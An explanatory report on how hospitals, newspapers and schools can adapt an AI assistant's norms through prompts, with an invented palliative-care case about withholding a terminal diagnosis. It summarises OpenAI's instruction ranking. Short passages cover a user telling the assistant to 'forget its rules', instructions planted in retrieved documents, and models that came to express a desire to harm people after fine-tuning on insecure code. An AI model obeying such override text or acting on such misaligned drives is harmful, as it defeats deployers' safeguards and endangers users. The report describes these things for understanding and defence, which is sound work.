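# Adapting an AI assistant's norms to a community or institution through prompts and examples

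## What can be changed without retraining the model

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. A few companies, called providers, train the large models behind most of these assistants. This training builds in norms, such as how frank to be about a prognosis, when to refuse, and whose wishes count. The institutions that configure an assistant for their own people, called deployers, may hold other norms. A hospital, a newspaper or a religious school that wants the assistant to follow its own standards can pay for further training, or it can leave the model as it is and change the text that the model reads each time someone uses it. The second approach is called context-level customization. It is cheap, takes effect at once and needs little technical skill. Whether it works for norms, which are hard to define, is less certain and depends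 partly on how these systems work.

### How providers make an assistant

The first phase, pre-training, teaches a large language model to predict how a document continues from its beginning. The model stores what it learns in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some account of what each character wants and believes, as well as a grasp of grammar. Pre-training therefore gives the model a great deal of knowledge and the ability to portray many characters, but it does not yet make the model an assistant.

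A prompt alone can make a pre-trained model act as a rough AI assistant, without any change to the model. In 2021, as Marks and colleagues recount, Amanda Askell and her co-workers placed fourteen sample conversations, each featuring a helpful assistant, before the user's question and let a pre-trained model continue the text. Because the examples all showed helpful answers, the most likely continuation was another helpful answer.

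Providers then post-train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights so that helpful and accurate responses become more likely and harmful ones less so. The resulting assistant has defaults, which it follows unless someone with the authority to change them does so, and some limits that no deployer can lift. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines a character the model could already play. They are unsure how complete that account is, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the argument, adds that heavier post-training may make future models less like characters. If the account is roughly right, a deployer is instructing something like an employee with settled habits, and a few examples may not be enough to change some of them.

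A model with weights θ assigns a probability P(y | c, x; θ) to each possible response y, given the user's message x and the deployer's text c. Context-level customization changes c, while training of any kind changes θ.

### The context window and what goes into it

The deployer's text has to fit in the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the text used in training. Providers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's larger current models have a window of a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Instructions, messages, earlier replies and attached files all count toward this limit. At each turn the software sends the model the whole conversation again along with the deployer's text, so a sentence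 the deployer deletes stops having any direct effect from the next message on.

Deployers mostly put three kinds of material there:

- A system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message.
- Demonstrations, each an example of a request with the response the community wants. Engineers also call this few-shot prompting.
- Documents fetched by search. The software looks through the institution's files for passages that bear on the question and pastes them in.

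Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two opposite mistakes in system prompts. Some engineers hard-code brittle logic for every situation, and others write guidance so general that it assumes background the model lacks. Anthropic recommends using a small, varied set of typical cases as examples rather than "a laundry list of edge cases".

A hospital might be able to fit all its current policies into a million-token prompt, but a model's accuracy and recall decline as its context window fills, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to how the models are built and trained. They relate every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and their training data contains fewer long texts than short ones. Retrieving only the relevant page avoids some of the decline, but the search may return the wrong page.

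### How fine-tuning differs

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data. The customer supplies requests paired with good answers, and the provider runs a training job that adjusts the model's weights until it produces similar answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty good ones. It recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, producing output in a fixed format, and correcting failures to follow instructions.

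The examples used for fine-tuning may be identical to the demonstrations a deployer would have put in a prompt. Anyone with access to the prompt can read, edit or remove the demonstrations there. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the examples take up no space in the context window and don't have to be repeated, but no one can read or edit their effect line by line. The training can also affect behavior the examples don't cover. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then expressed a desire to harm people. OpenAI assesses each fine-tuned model in thirteen safety categories and blocks any that fails too often.

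Fine-tuning has also become harder to buy. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-service fine-tuning to newcomers on May 7, 2026, and will stop new training jobs for its remaining active customers on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. Tessl, a software company, says on its blog that institutions can still use managed fine-tuning for Google's Gemini and, through Amazon, for Anthropic's Claude, or retrain open-source models themselves.

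### Style, facts, scope and norms

An institution may want to change only the assistant's style, as when a children's hospital asks for short sentences and no Latin. It may want to add facts that the model could not have learned, such as this month's visiting hours, or change the scope of the work, as when a school wants its mathematics tutor to decline history essays. Or it may want the assistant to follow a norm, a standard of conduct, such as a newspaper's rule against naming a suspect before the police bring charges.

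Sentence length and visiting hours are easy to check, but the newspaper's rule against naming suspects requires judgment in cases nobody wrote down. A suspect might name himself on television or turn out to be the minister of justice, or a reporter might ask the assistant to summarize a foreign paper that has already printed the name. An experienced editor settles such cases by thinking about what the rule is for, and the assistant has to do the same with whatever the deployer has put in its context window.

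Providers face this difficulty with their own rulebooks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, notes that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". It generally favors cultivating judgment, which adapts to new cases but is harder to predict and evaluate, and keeps firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would be severe or people would exploit flexibility. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts more weight on explicit published rules, but compares them to a written constitution that still needs case law to settle what its drafters did not foresee. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so a hospital with two pages of instructions and no control over training has no reason to expect perfect compliance either.

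Norms are also harder to set through a prompt than local facts, such as a ward's visiting hours, because the model already has habits about honesty, privacy and family. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on system prompts and similar standing instructions. Several of those papers suggest that models follow values their makers built in, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user defines.

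### A palliative-care unit

A local norm is a standard that a culture, a profession or an organization wants the assistant to follow, and a single conversation can fall under all three. For example, a hospital's palliative-care unit, which looks after people with life-threatening illness, might serve families of several traditions and set up an assistant for patients, relatives and staff. The assistant explains medicines, translates, drafts notes and answers questions at any hour. Doctors have told one patient's daughter that his cancer is terminal. He does not know, and the family wants to keep it that way. She asks the assistant to help her describe his treatment to him gently, without revealing that the cancer is terminal. The next evening, her father asks the same assistant whether he is going to get better.

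The hospital is invented, but the request is common. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, a 2026 qualitative study, the palliative physicians interviewed cited withholding information at the family's request most often as a source of moral conflict.

The daughter is following a norm of her culture, in which grave illness is the family's affair and relatives shield the patient. Kıraç Utku and Şengür (2025), in *Truth-Telling to Palliative Care Patients from the Relatives’ Point of View*, surveyed 100 family caregivers, all Muslim, at a palliative unit in Istanbul. They found that 67% did not want the patient told of irreversible deterioration and the possible course of dying, while 96% wanted to be told themselves. But 71% said they would want to know if they were the patient. The survey covered only one unit and included no patients. Still,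 *Mapping potential cultural and religious tensions in end-of-life care for Muslim patients*, a 2026 scoping review, describes the same split and raises the question of whether silence protects the patient or spares the relative a painful conversation. In China, according to *Chinese medical teachers’ cultural attitudes influence palliative care education* (2021), doctors usually inform the family first and the family usually asks for silence, although research finds that patients favor disclosure more often than their relatives do.

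Differences between countries can also be smaller than people assume. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, a 2025 review, cites a survey of cancer doctors, with some questions about children, in which 16.3% of doctors in Japan deferred disclosure to the family, compared with 6.9% in the United States. A culture's norm is a tendency, so nobody can tell from it what this particular man wants.

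The American Medical Association's ethics code sets a professional norm that doctors must not withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient cannot decide. Doctors may still convey the news over time, at a pace the patient can manage. A patient may also ask not to hear it, or name someone else to receive it, as long as the request reflects what the patient really wants. Clinicians are therefore usually advised to tell the family that the team respects their values but will not lie, and then to ask the patient whether he would like to receive information himself or have his relatives receive it. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (2026), a paper on an aggressive brain cancer, gives this advice.

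The hospital also has its own norms, which tend to concern who does what. Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024), which runs hospitals in England, has a written policy on breaking bad news that covers doctors, nurses, midwives and allied health professionals. Where that policy is inconsistent with the trust's conflict-of-interest policy, the latter applies. Under older guidance from Salisbury NHS (2009), staff should listen to the family's worries and check whether the patient ever gave permission to share the diagnosis with relatives. Suppose that in the invented hospital, only the senior doctor in charge or a deputy they name may disclose a terminal diagnosis.

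The father is still waiting for an answer. Reassuring him would be deceptive, which the professional norm forbids. If the assistant tells him the truth, it usurps the senior doctor's role, and he may read on a screen something he had asked not to hear. He will draw his own conclusion even if the assistant takes the seemingly safer course of referring him to the doctor, because it has answered all his other questions plainly. The assistant may not even be able to tell which family member is typing, or whether anyone has asked the father how much he wants to know. Meanwhile, a nurse going off shift wants a handover summary, which has to state the full diagnosis.

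### What would count as adequate

The unit could write a system prompt for all this in an afternoon, but reading it through won't show whether it is adequate. Neumann and colleagues sorted the claims in the 287 papers they reviewed by whether standing instructions helped or hindered a given goal. They found claims on both sides for every goal they identified, including alignment with stated values, stability, security and ease of auditing. They ran no models, and their search stopped at 2025, so the review doesn't show how often prompts fail in the newest assistants. But it weakens the assumption that anyone can predict an assistant's behavior from its instructions, and they warn that rules built on that assumption create a "false sense of control". The unit therefore has to judge the prompt by what the assistant does, and four tests cover what it needs to establish.

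1. The text conveys the norm. In ordinary cases the assistant responds as the unit's own experienced staff would want. Some of the reviewed papers found that models enforce certain stated rules and neglect others in the same prompt.

2. The norm holds in unforeseen cases. The father may never ask whether he is dying. He may ask why the nurses have stopped taking his blood, forty messages into a conversation about football. Long conversations, conflicting instructions and unfamiliar subjects are where the reviewed papers report that instructions lose their grip.

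3. The hospital can check the result. Someone other than the author of the prompt can find out how the assistant behaves, and can do so again after an edit or after the provider replaces the model, since the same words can have different effects on different models.

4. Baseline safeguards stay intact. These are protections meant to hold in every deployment, whatever the local norms. Instructions that make the assistant discreet about a prognosis must not also make it evasive when the father asks how much morphine is dangerous.

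## Deciding whether an assistant's norms should differ between communities

The palliative-care unit could leave its assistant's norms as the provider set them. Every hospital with the same model would then handle a terminal diagnosis in the same way, and nobody on the ward would have to write or test anything. An institution that wants something different needs a reason. The usual one comes from pluralism, the view that people can reasonably hold different values and that no single ranking settles the differences. As an argument about AI assistants it has four steps:

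1. Reasonable people disagree about values.
2. An assistant that behaves the same way for everyone imposes one answer where they disagree.
3. Communities have a claim to run their own affairs.
4. Assistants should therefore adapt to the communities they serve.

AI researchers have written mostly about the disagreement. The claim to self-government comes from political philosophers, who have debated it since the 1970s in work on minority rights.

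### Disagreement and relativism

Discussions of AI ethics often return to the same ideals, such as privacy and justice. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that people still differ a good deal over how to put those ideals into practice. On the palliative ward, the daughter and the doctor both want to treat the father kindly, but they disagree about whether kindness means telling him.

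When two cultures disagree, it doesn't follow that both are right, any more than it did when doctors disagreed about bloodletting. A critic may add that anyone who accepts each culture's answer as correct for that culture is a relativist, and has no grounds to object to any custom, however cruel.

Pluralists don't need relativism, and it would undermine their argument, because the claim that communities should run their own affairs is a moral claim about all communities, including those that would prefer to run their neighbors'. Pluralists do need a way to identify the questions that have several acceptable answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if nearly everyone would agree with it whatever their background. It calls an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but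 inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A local norm should therefore not change what an assistant says about how much morphine is dangerous, which has a correct answer, but it can change how the assistant breaks bad news, since there are several reasonable ways to do so.

This definition relies partly on how many people hold a view, so a prejudice that a third of a country shares could pass as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues allow for further restrictions from above, for example on safety grounds, but then somebody has to make a moral judgment that can't come from a survey.

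*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes a contractualist approach instead, in which a norm is acceptable if the people with a stake in it could agree to it on fair terms despite their different values. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) defends a similar approach, arguing that it prevents domination, where one party imposes its view on the rest. A widespread prejudice fails this test because its targets have good reason to reject it. The ward can apply the test by asking whether the father would have accepted the rule about his diagnosis if someone had explained it to him before he fell ill.

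### Whether one assistant means one answer

Providers usually post-train a model on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the *Roadmap*, this fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation between people as noise. The average also doesn't represent everyone, and Sorensen and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which many models leaned toward the views of wealthy, liberal Americans.

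Post-training may also make a model harder to move away from that average. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pre-trained and post-trained versions of models from three open families. Each model read a task description and some examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and then predicted the next answer. The post-trained version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Post-training did little harm on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, and often helped, so the models could still learn from examples. They did worse when the examples had to override a habit. The models were small, with 8 to 14 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in today's leading assistants.

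When giving advice, an assistant can avoid choosing one community's norms by asking people what they value or describing several views. But many norms concern what the assistant does, and whatever it does when the father asks about his recovery, it follows somebody's norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010, revised 2024) attributes the same point about governments to the philosopher Will Kymlicka. A state can decline to establish a religion, but it has to run its schools in some language, and that choice gives native speakers an advantage. The comparison is imperfect, since a state can compel its citizens and a hospital can buy a different model. But switching achieves little if all the available models favor the same norms.

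### Whose affairs, and on what grounds

Kymlicka bases his case for minority cultures on individual freedom, because people choose how to live from the options their culture gives them. People born into the majority get those options without effort, since the schools and public holidays already suit them, while people born into a minority face a disadvantage they didn't choose. He thinks the resulting claim to self-government is strongest for indigenous peoples and other nations that a larger state absorbed by force. Immigrants chose to move, so he thinks their claim is weaker and covers exemptions and fair terms of integration.

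Brian Barry, a critic of this view, thought that people should bear the burdens of their own beliefs. He argued that a job is still open to someone whose religion makes them unwilling to take it. Defenders reply that an opportunity is not really open if taking it requires too great a sacrifice. Chandran Kukathas denies that groups have rights at all. He thinks individuals have a right to form and leave associations, and that the state should otherwise leave these associations alone, even when they keep their children illiterate.

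The work discussed above is about peoples, not institutions such as hospitals. A hospital's claim to set an assistant's norms rests on its legal responsibility for patients and its staff's expertise. A newspaper can appeal to editorial freedom, and a church to the fact that its adult members can leave. A national government may have a democratic mandate, but its citizens can't easily leave, which is a reason to examine more closely what it asks an assistant to do.

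Even a strong claim to self-government gives outsiders only a reason not to interfere when a community adapts an assistant. It doesn't oblige a provider to build whatever the community wants, and OpenAI limits how far local versions of its assistant may depart from the standard one. The claim also doesn't justify effects on other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that when an AI system places little burden on outsiders, it is no great loss if each party runs its own, but that when the burden is substantial, the parties need to agree on common rules. The self-government argument therefore supports adaptation best where the people who live with the norm also accept it.

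### Three kinds of pluralism

"Adapting" an assistant can mean making it pluralistic in any of the three ways the *Roadmap* defines. The hospital's assistant would behave quite differently under each. Suppose the daughter asks it whether the family should tell her father.

An Overton-pluralistic model responds to a question x with all the reasonable answers y, which together form the window W(x). The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The assistant would tell the daughter that some people think a patient is entitled to know, that others think relatives should bear the knowledge for him, and that many clinicians would first ask him how much he wants to hear.

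A steerably pluralistic model gives responses that faithfully reflect a perspective someone specifies, which may be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. An assistant steered toward the hospital's policy would tell the daughter that the staff won't lie to her father and will ask him what he wants to know. It would also offer to help her prepare for that conversation. A hospital in another country could steer the same model toward speaking to the family first.

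A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it. If that population were the relatives in the Istanbul survey, the assistant would favor withholding information from the patient in about two conversations out of three. What a patient learned would then depend on chance. The approach is better suited to simulating a population, for instance to test a leaflet on simulated families before printing it. Sorensen and colleagues themselves consider randomness undesirable where someone needs tight control over a model's behavior.

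Customization by an institution belongs to the steerable kind. The *Roadmap* lists it as an important application of steering, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a paper on AI decisions in organizations, classifies differences between organizations the same way. A hospital, for example, wants one consistent policy that it has chosen, and neither a full range of views nor a random draw from them provides that. In the notation of the previous section, the attribute a is part of the deployer's text c.

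A model can change its output for a community without adapting to it faithfully. For example, it may react strongly to a phrase such as "Muslim family" but merely reproduce a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore distinguishes responsiveness, meaning only that the output changes, from fidelity, which requires independent evidence that it changed in the right direction. Correct decisions are also weak evidence of faithful adaptation. *Whose Alignment?* reports that, in one domain, models reached similar accuracy although they differed widely in how closely their decision process followed the organization's.

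It also matters who steers the assistant. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steerable pluralism with "user sovereignty", which fits a person who sets up an assistant for private use. On the ward, however, the father is talking to an assistant whose prompt the hospital wrote.

### Standards that come with a job

Some differences between assistants' norms can be justified even when the communities they serve share the same values. A lawyer who learns that a client is guilty must normally keep it secret, while a reporter who learns the same thing may publish it. The two may have the same values, but their work gives them different obligations to different people.

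Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build a general account of AI alignment on this idea. They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. They reject the common assumption that a system should satisfy its users' preferences, because preferences change over time, conflict between settings, and can be shaped by oppressive or addictive surroundings. People also construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone, but it can mislead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that post-training already relies partly on such standards, since the people who compare responses usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless each one is, rather than which one they would enjoy.

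On this account, the hospital's assistant should differ from the newspaper's because it does a different job, whatever a survey of values finds. Even if every patient on the ward enjoyed gossip, the assistant should still keep their diagnoses confidential. Wu and Bodhwani likewise warn against treating a role as another demographic group, since a role may reflect the responsibilities of a situation rather than the preferences of the people in it.

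Professional standards also vary from place to place, however. American rules and Chinese practice differ on disclosing a grave diagnosis, for example. The argument from roles therefore moves part of the cultural disagreement into the professions without resolving it. Professions may also write codes that serve their own interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would include the other people affected, here patients and relatives, and would ask what the parties would have agreed to where real negotiation is impractical. An assistant's designer could easily imagine an agreement that suits the designer.

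It is also unclear whether a nurse's duties transfer to software that has no license to lose. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, puts their values ahead of a passing request, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. Such an assistant can help the daughter find gentle words, but it won't deceive her father for her. Staff can explain this to a family without ranking cultures, which makes it a firmer basis for the unit's rule than any claim about what Muslims or Americans believe.

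### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Self-government for a group can give some members power over others. Political philosophers call this the problem of minorities within minorities, and they have in mind dissenters, women, children and sexual minorities. In response, Kymlicka defends external protections, which are claims a group makes against outsiders to reduce its exposure to the larger society's economic and political power. He rejects internal restrictions, which are claims a group makes against its own members.

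A religious school may want its assistant to follow the school's calendar and describe its rites in the school's own terms. These requests would protect the school from a distant company's defaults. If the school also wants the assistant to hide the existence of a national helpline from pupils, it is restricting the pupils.

The family's silence about a diagnosis can protect the father or restrict him. If he has said that he doesn't want to hear bad news, an assistant that respects his wish protects him from a medical culture in which doctors insist on telling patients. Once he asks for the truth, the same silence restricts him. The instruction may be worded identically in both cases, so nobody can tell which it does just by reading the prompt.

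Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, saw a conflict between protecting cultural groups and securing equality for the women in them. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the text of a talk she gave in 2001, describes an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after forty years of marriage. At 73, she was expected to depend on her birth family or on charity. India's Supreme Court ordered the husband to support her. Many Muslims objected that the Hindu majority had no right to enforce their marriage law, and in 1986 the government passed an act overturning the judgment. The act protected a minority from outsiders by restricting some of its own members, which is why Kymlicka's two categories are hard to separate in practice.

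Okin concluded that anyone claiming rights for a group must make sure its women have been consulted, and that the group should not be represented only by "the elders or the men". She also thought that a group seeking official recognition in a liberal society should at least give men and women basic equality. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, calls such a requirement "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive", because nobody can measure equality precisely enough to apply it and because the requirement invites missionary zeal. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objects that Okin's own examples, which include wife-murder and kidnapping by immigrant men, portray minority cultures as monolithic. The philosopher Jeff Spinner-Halev argues that the state can't simply force a group that has suffered oppression to stop discriminating.

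These replies are stronger against a state that coerces a minority than against a provider that declines to supply a tool. If a company refuses to build an assistant that hides divorce law from women, the group's customs stay as they were. None of the three replies undermines Okin's demand for consultation. Group leaders tend to suppress dissent to present a united front, a point Times Higher Education credits to the philosopher Yael Tamir in its review of the book that grew out of the debate. The person who tells a system prompt's author what a community's norms are will often be one of those leaders.

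Kymlicka reports in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* that virtually all liberal defenders of minority rights consider the right to leave one's group crucial but dispute what it requires. Kukathas thinks the legal freedom to leave is enough. Joseph Raz would also require knowledge of the alternatives and the skills to succeed among them, and Okin wanted the state to act against practices that keep women from leaving. Assistants affect whether Raz's condition is met, because people now use them to learn about their alternatives. A reporter who dislikes the newspaper's assistant can use another at home, but a pupil with a school tablet or a patient too weak to hold a phone may have access to only one. In such cases, the institution should be slower to restrict what its assistant will discuss.

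### Treating a culture as uniform

Critics have long accused multiculturalists of essentialism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* defines cultural essentialism as the belief that all members of a group share some characteristic that sets them apart from everyone else. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues that war, trade and migration have mixed cultures too thoroughly for this to be true, and that anyone who tries to preserve a culture ends up favoring one supposedly pure version of it. Kymlicka accepts that cultures have mixed, but replies that people still belong to distinct societies with their own languages and institutions, and that the aim is to let members continue their practices for as long as they wish.

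A system prompt makes the problem worse. An instruction such as "our patients are Muslim, so speak to the family first" turns a tendency among Muslim patients into a rule for each one. Accurate averages don't prevent this. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that half of the whole population will choose A, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. A model that matched a country's average views on disclosure could be just as wrong about the country's religious minority or its young people.

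Outsiders also tend to exaggerate how much groups differ. Kymlicka notes that opinion polls in Western democracies have found no statistical difference between national minorities and majorities in their support for liberal principles.

One way around the difficulty is to adopt a procedure as the local norm instead of a description of the community. "Ask each patient how much he wants to know, and whom else we may tell" is a rule the unit can apply to everyone, even though its patients differ. The rule isn't neutral, since some families will protest that the question itself reveals the diagnosis, but it doesn't require guessing what this father believes.

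### One assistant with several perspectives

An adapted assistant may also tell a group only what the group already thinks. This is more serious when a norm affects what people believe than when it affects only what they do. A newspaper's rule against naming suspects limits what its staff publish, but they can still disagree with it. An assistant that gives members of a political party only the party's account of an election leaves them less informed. Sorensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, which is a reason to be wary of adapting an assistant's answers to a group's beliefs.

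An alternative to customization is a single assistant that presents several perspectives to everyone. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to build one by training a single model, which can be small, to set out the perspectives by itself. An earlier system combined a general model with several community-specific ones and needed another model to merge their answers. An assistant that presents several perspectives has advantages over a customized one because nobody has to sort users by culture, dissenters find their own views among the answers, and a group's leaders can't use a prompt to filter what members hear.

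Someone still has to decide which views fall inside the window. If it is too wide, the assistant gives weak positions a false balance with strong ones, and if it is too narrow, the assistant leaves out minority views. There is little evidence that models can do this well for particular communities. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose judgments counted. Only four dealt with presenting a range of views, and all four used a general population as their reference rather than a particular country or subgroup. Presenting a range of views is also not neutral between communities. A religious school may regard an even-handed list of positions on a point of doctrine as taking a position that the school rejects.

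The larger difficulty is that a range of views can't settle what the assistant should do. The newspaper's assistant has to either include the suspect's name in the draft or leave it out. When the father asks whether he is going to get better, he needs an answer rather than a survey of opinions on truth-telling. In such cases the institution has to choose a norm, and steering is the way to convey it to the assistant.

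When someone wants help making up their own mind, the case for setting out the main views is stronger than the case for following the institution's policy, and an institution can write this into its instructions. For example, a medical unit's prompt could tell the assistant to set out the main views when relatives ask what they ought to do, and to follow the unit's policy when it speaks to the patient.

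## Deciding which norms may be changed, by whom, and what users are told

The palliative-care unit can decide on a norm by itself, but it shares control of the assistant with others. The provider trained the model and set limits on it, the hospital writes the system prompt, and the father types his own requests. When their instructions conflict, the provider's rules determine which the assistant should follow, and therefore how much the hospital can change. The hospital must still decide who on its staff may edit the prompt and what patients should know about it.

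### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. It ranks instructions by five levels of authority, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. When instructions conflict, the one at the higher level overrides the one below it.

- Root rules come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains. No message in a conversation can override them. Most are prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law.
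- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or according to the user's age. Deployers and users can't change them.
- Developer instructions come from whoever builds an application on the model, such as the hospital.
- User instructions come from the person typing. Some of OpenAI's own defaults also have this level, and a deployer or a user can override those with an explicit instruction.
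- Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and context alone can override them. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

Despite its name, the hospital's system prompt counts as a developer instruction, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. OpenAI may also add system messages that the hospital never sees.

For each response, the model should first collect every instruction that might apply. It should then discard any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes, and follow the rest. Suppose the hospital's prompt reserves questions about prognosis for the senior doctor, and the father tells the assistant to forget its rules and give him the prognosis. His instruction ranks below the hospital's,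 so the assistant should refer him to the doctor. If the hospital had written nothing on the subject, the assistant would have followed his request.

Royal Wolverhampton ranks its conflict-of-interest policy above its policy on breaking bad news, but OpenAI gives all of a deployer's instructions the same rank. If the hospital-wide rules arrive in one message and the ward's rules in a later one, the assistant follows the ward's rules wherever the two conflict, unless the instructions specify otherwise. Documents fetched by search have no authority by default, because an outsider could have planted instructions in them. The assistant therefore treats a disclosure policy stored only in the search folder as information, unless the system prompt instructs it to follow that policy.

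Deployers have more freedom to forbid things than to permit them. Forbidding something the defaults allow seldom conflicts with a root or system rule, so the hospital may confine its assistant to medicines and ward routine. Deployers can permit something the defaults forbid only if the default is set at the developer level or below. OpenAI lets deployers add restrictions because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. That may be true of shopping assistants, but patients don't choose a ward based on its assistant, and pupils can't easily change schools because of one.

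### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version groups the rules under five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command, which ranks instructions, "fundamentally unchanged", so a hospital that planned its prompt around the five levels doesn't have to start again.

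*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new Model Spec with the August version. Of the additions it reports, the most important for local norms is a default, under the heading of care, that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. The reason is that an assistant's work affects people other than the user, including those who appear in a task and those who rely on its result. Where those norms allow several reasonable approaches, the model should briefly explain the main tradeoffs if the user is likely to want to compare them.

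Under this default, when a nurse asks for a handover summary, it should include the full diagnosis even if the prompt never mentions handovers. The default is less useful for the father's question, because the relevant norms of the family, the profession and the hospital conflict. The model's knowledge of medical practice also comes largely from its training and may not match practice in Istanbul or Beijing. A hospital still has to write down norms for matters on which its own setting is unusual or divided.

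The revision also affects what a deployer has to spell out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or deployer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it should not infer such a request from what people might want to hear. A religious school that wants its assistant to teach doctrine from within the faith has to say so in the prompt, since the school's name alone won't be enough. OpenAI also removed most of its guidance on style, including an instruction to be warm, and expects people's preferences to guide style instead. A ward that relied on that instruction should now ask for warmth in its prompt.

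One of OpenAI's examples resembles the father's situation. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model either places the order without asking or flatly refuses. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. Suppose the father told staff in March that he didn't want to hear bad news, and asks in May whether he is dying. By the same reasoning, the assistant should neither treat his earlier wish as final nor ignore it. It could ask whether he would like to talk about it now, and offer to call the doctor.

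OpenAI changed its rule on side effects from a root rule to a user-level default, so a deployer or user can now waive it. The rule requires the model to get explicit, specific permission before it burdens the user far beyond what the request implies, or harms others beyond what social norms accept. The change matters once an assistant can send messages to relatives or change appointments. A new root rule, which no deployer can waive, requires the model to cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct or shut it down. Most other rules remain defaults that users and deployers can change, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

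A hospital shouldn't assume that the product it is buying fully follows the Model Spec. OpenAI repeated in October that its models do not yet do so, and how well they respect the ranking in practice needs separate testing. The father's question is a hard case, and Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in such cases.

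### Local versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) reports that governments have asked the company for "sovereign AI" that is not just translated but adapted to their own laws, culture and values, and built on a leading model that few countries could develop themselves. As part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions, OpenAI is testing the idea in Estonia with a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

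OpenAI sets some limits, which it calls red lines, on every deployment, including those for governments. It will not allow anyone to use its models for severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out targeted or large-scale exclusion and manipulation, and uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. It commits to protecting its users' privacy. Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged in October.

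OpenAI makes further promises about products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT:

- People should have easy access to trustworthy information that matters for their safety.
- Localization may affect language or tone, but may not change the substance or balance of facts.
- If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, each affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content itself. The model must also identify anything added.

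If a country banned publishing a suspect's name before trial, a student who asked the consumer version of ChatGPT about a case would get an answer without the name. The student would also get a notice that the law required the omission, so they would know there was something to look up elsewhere.

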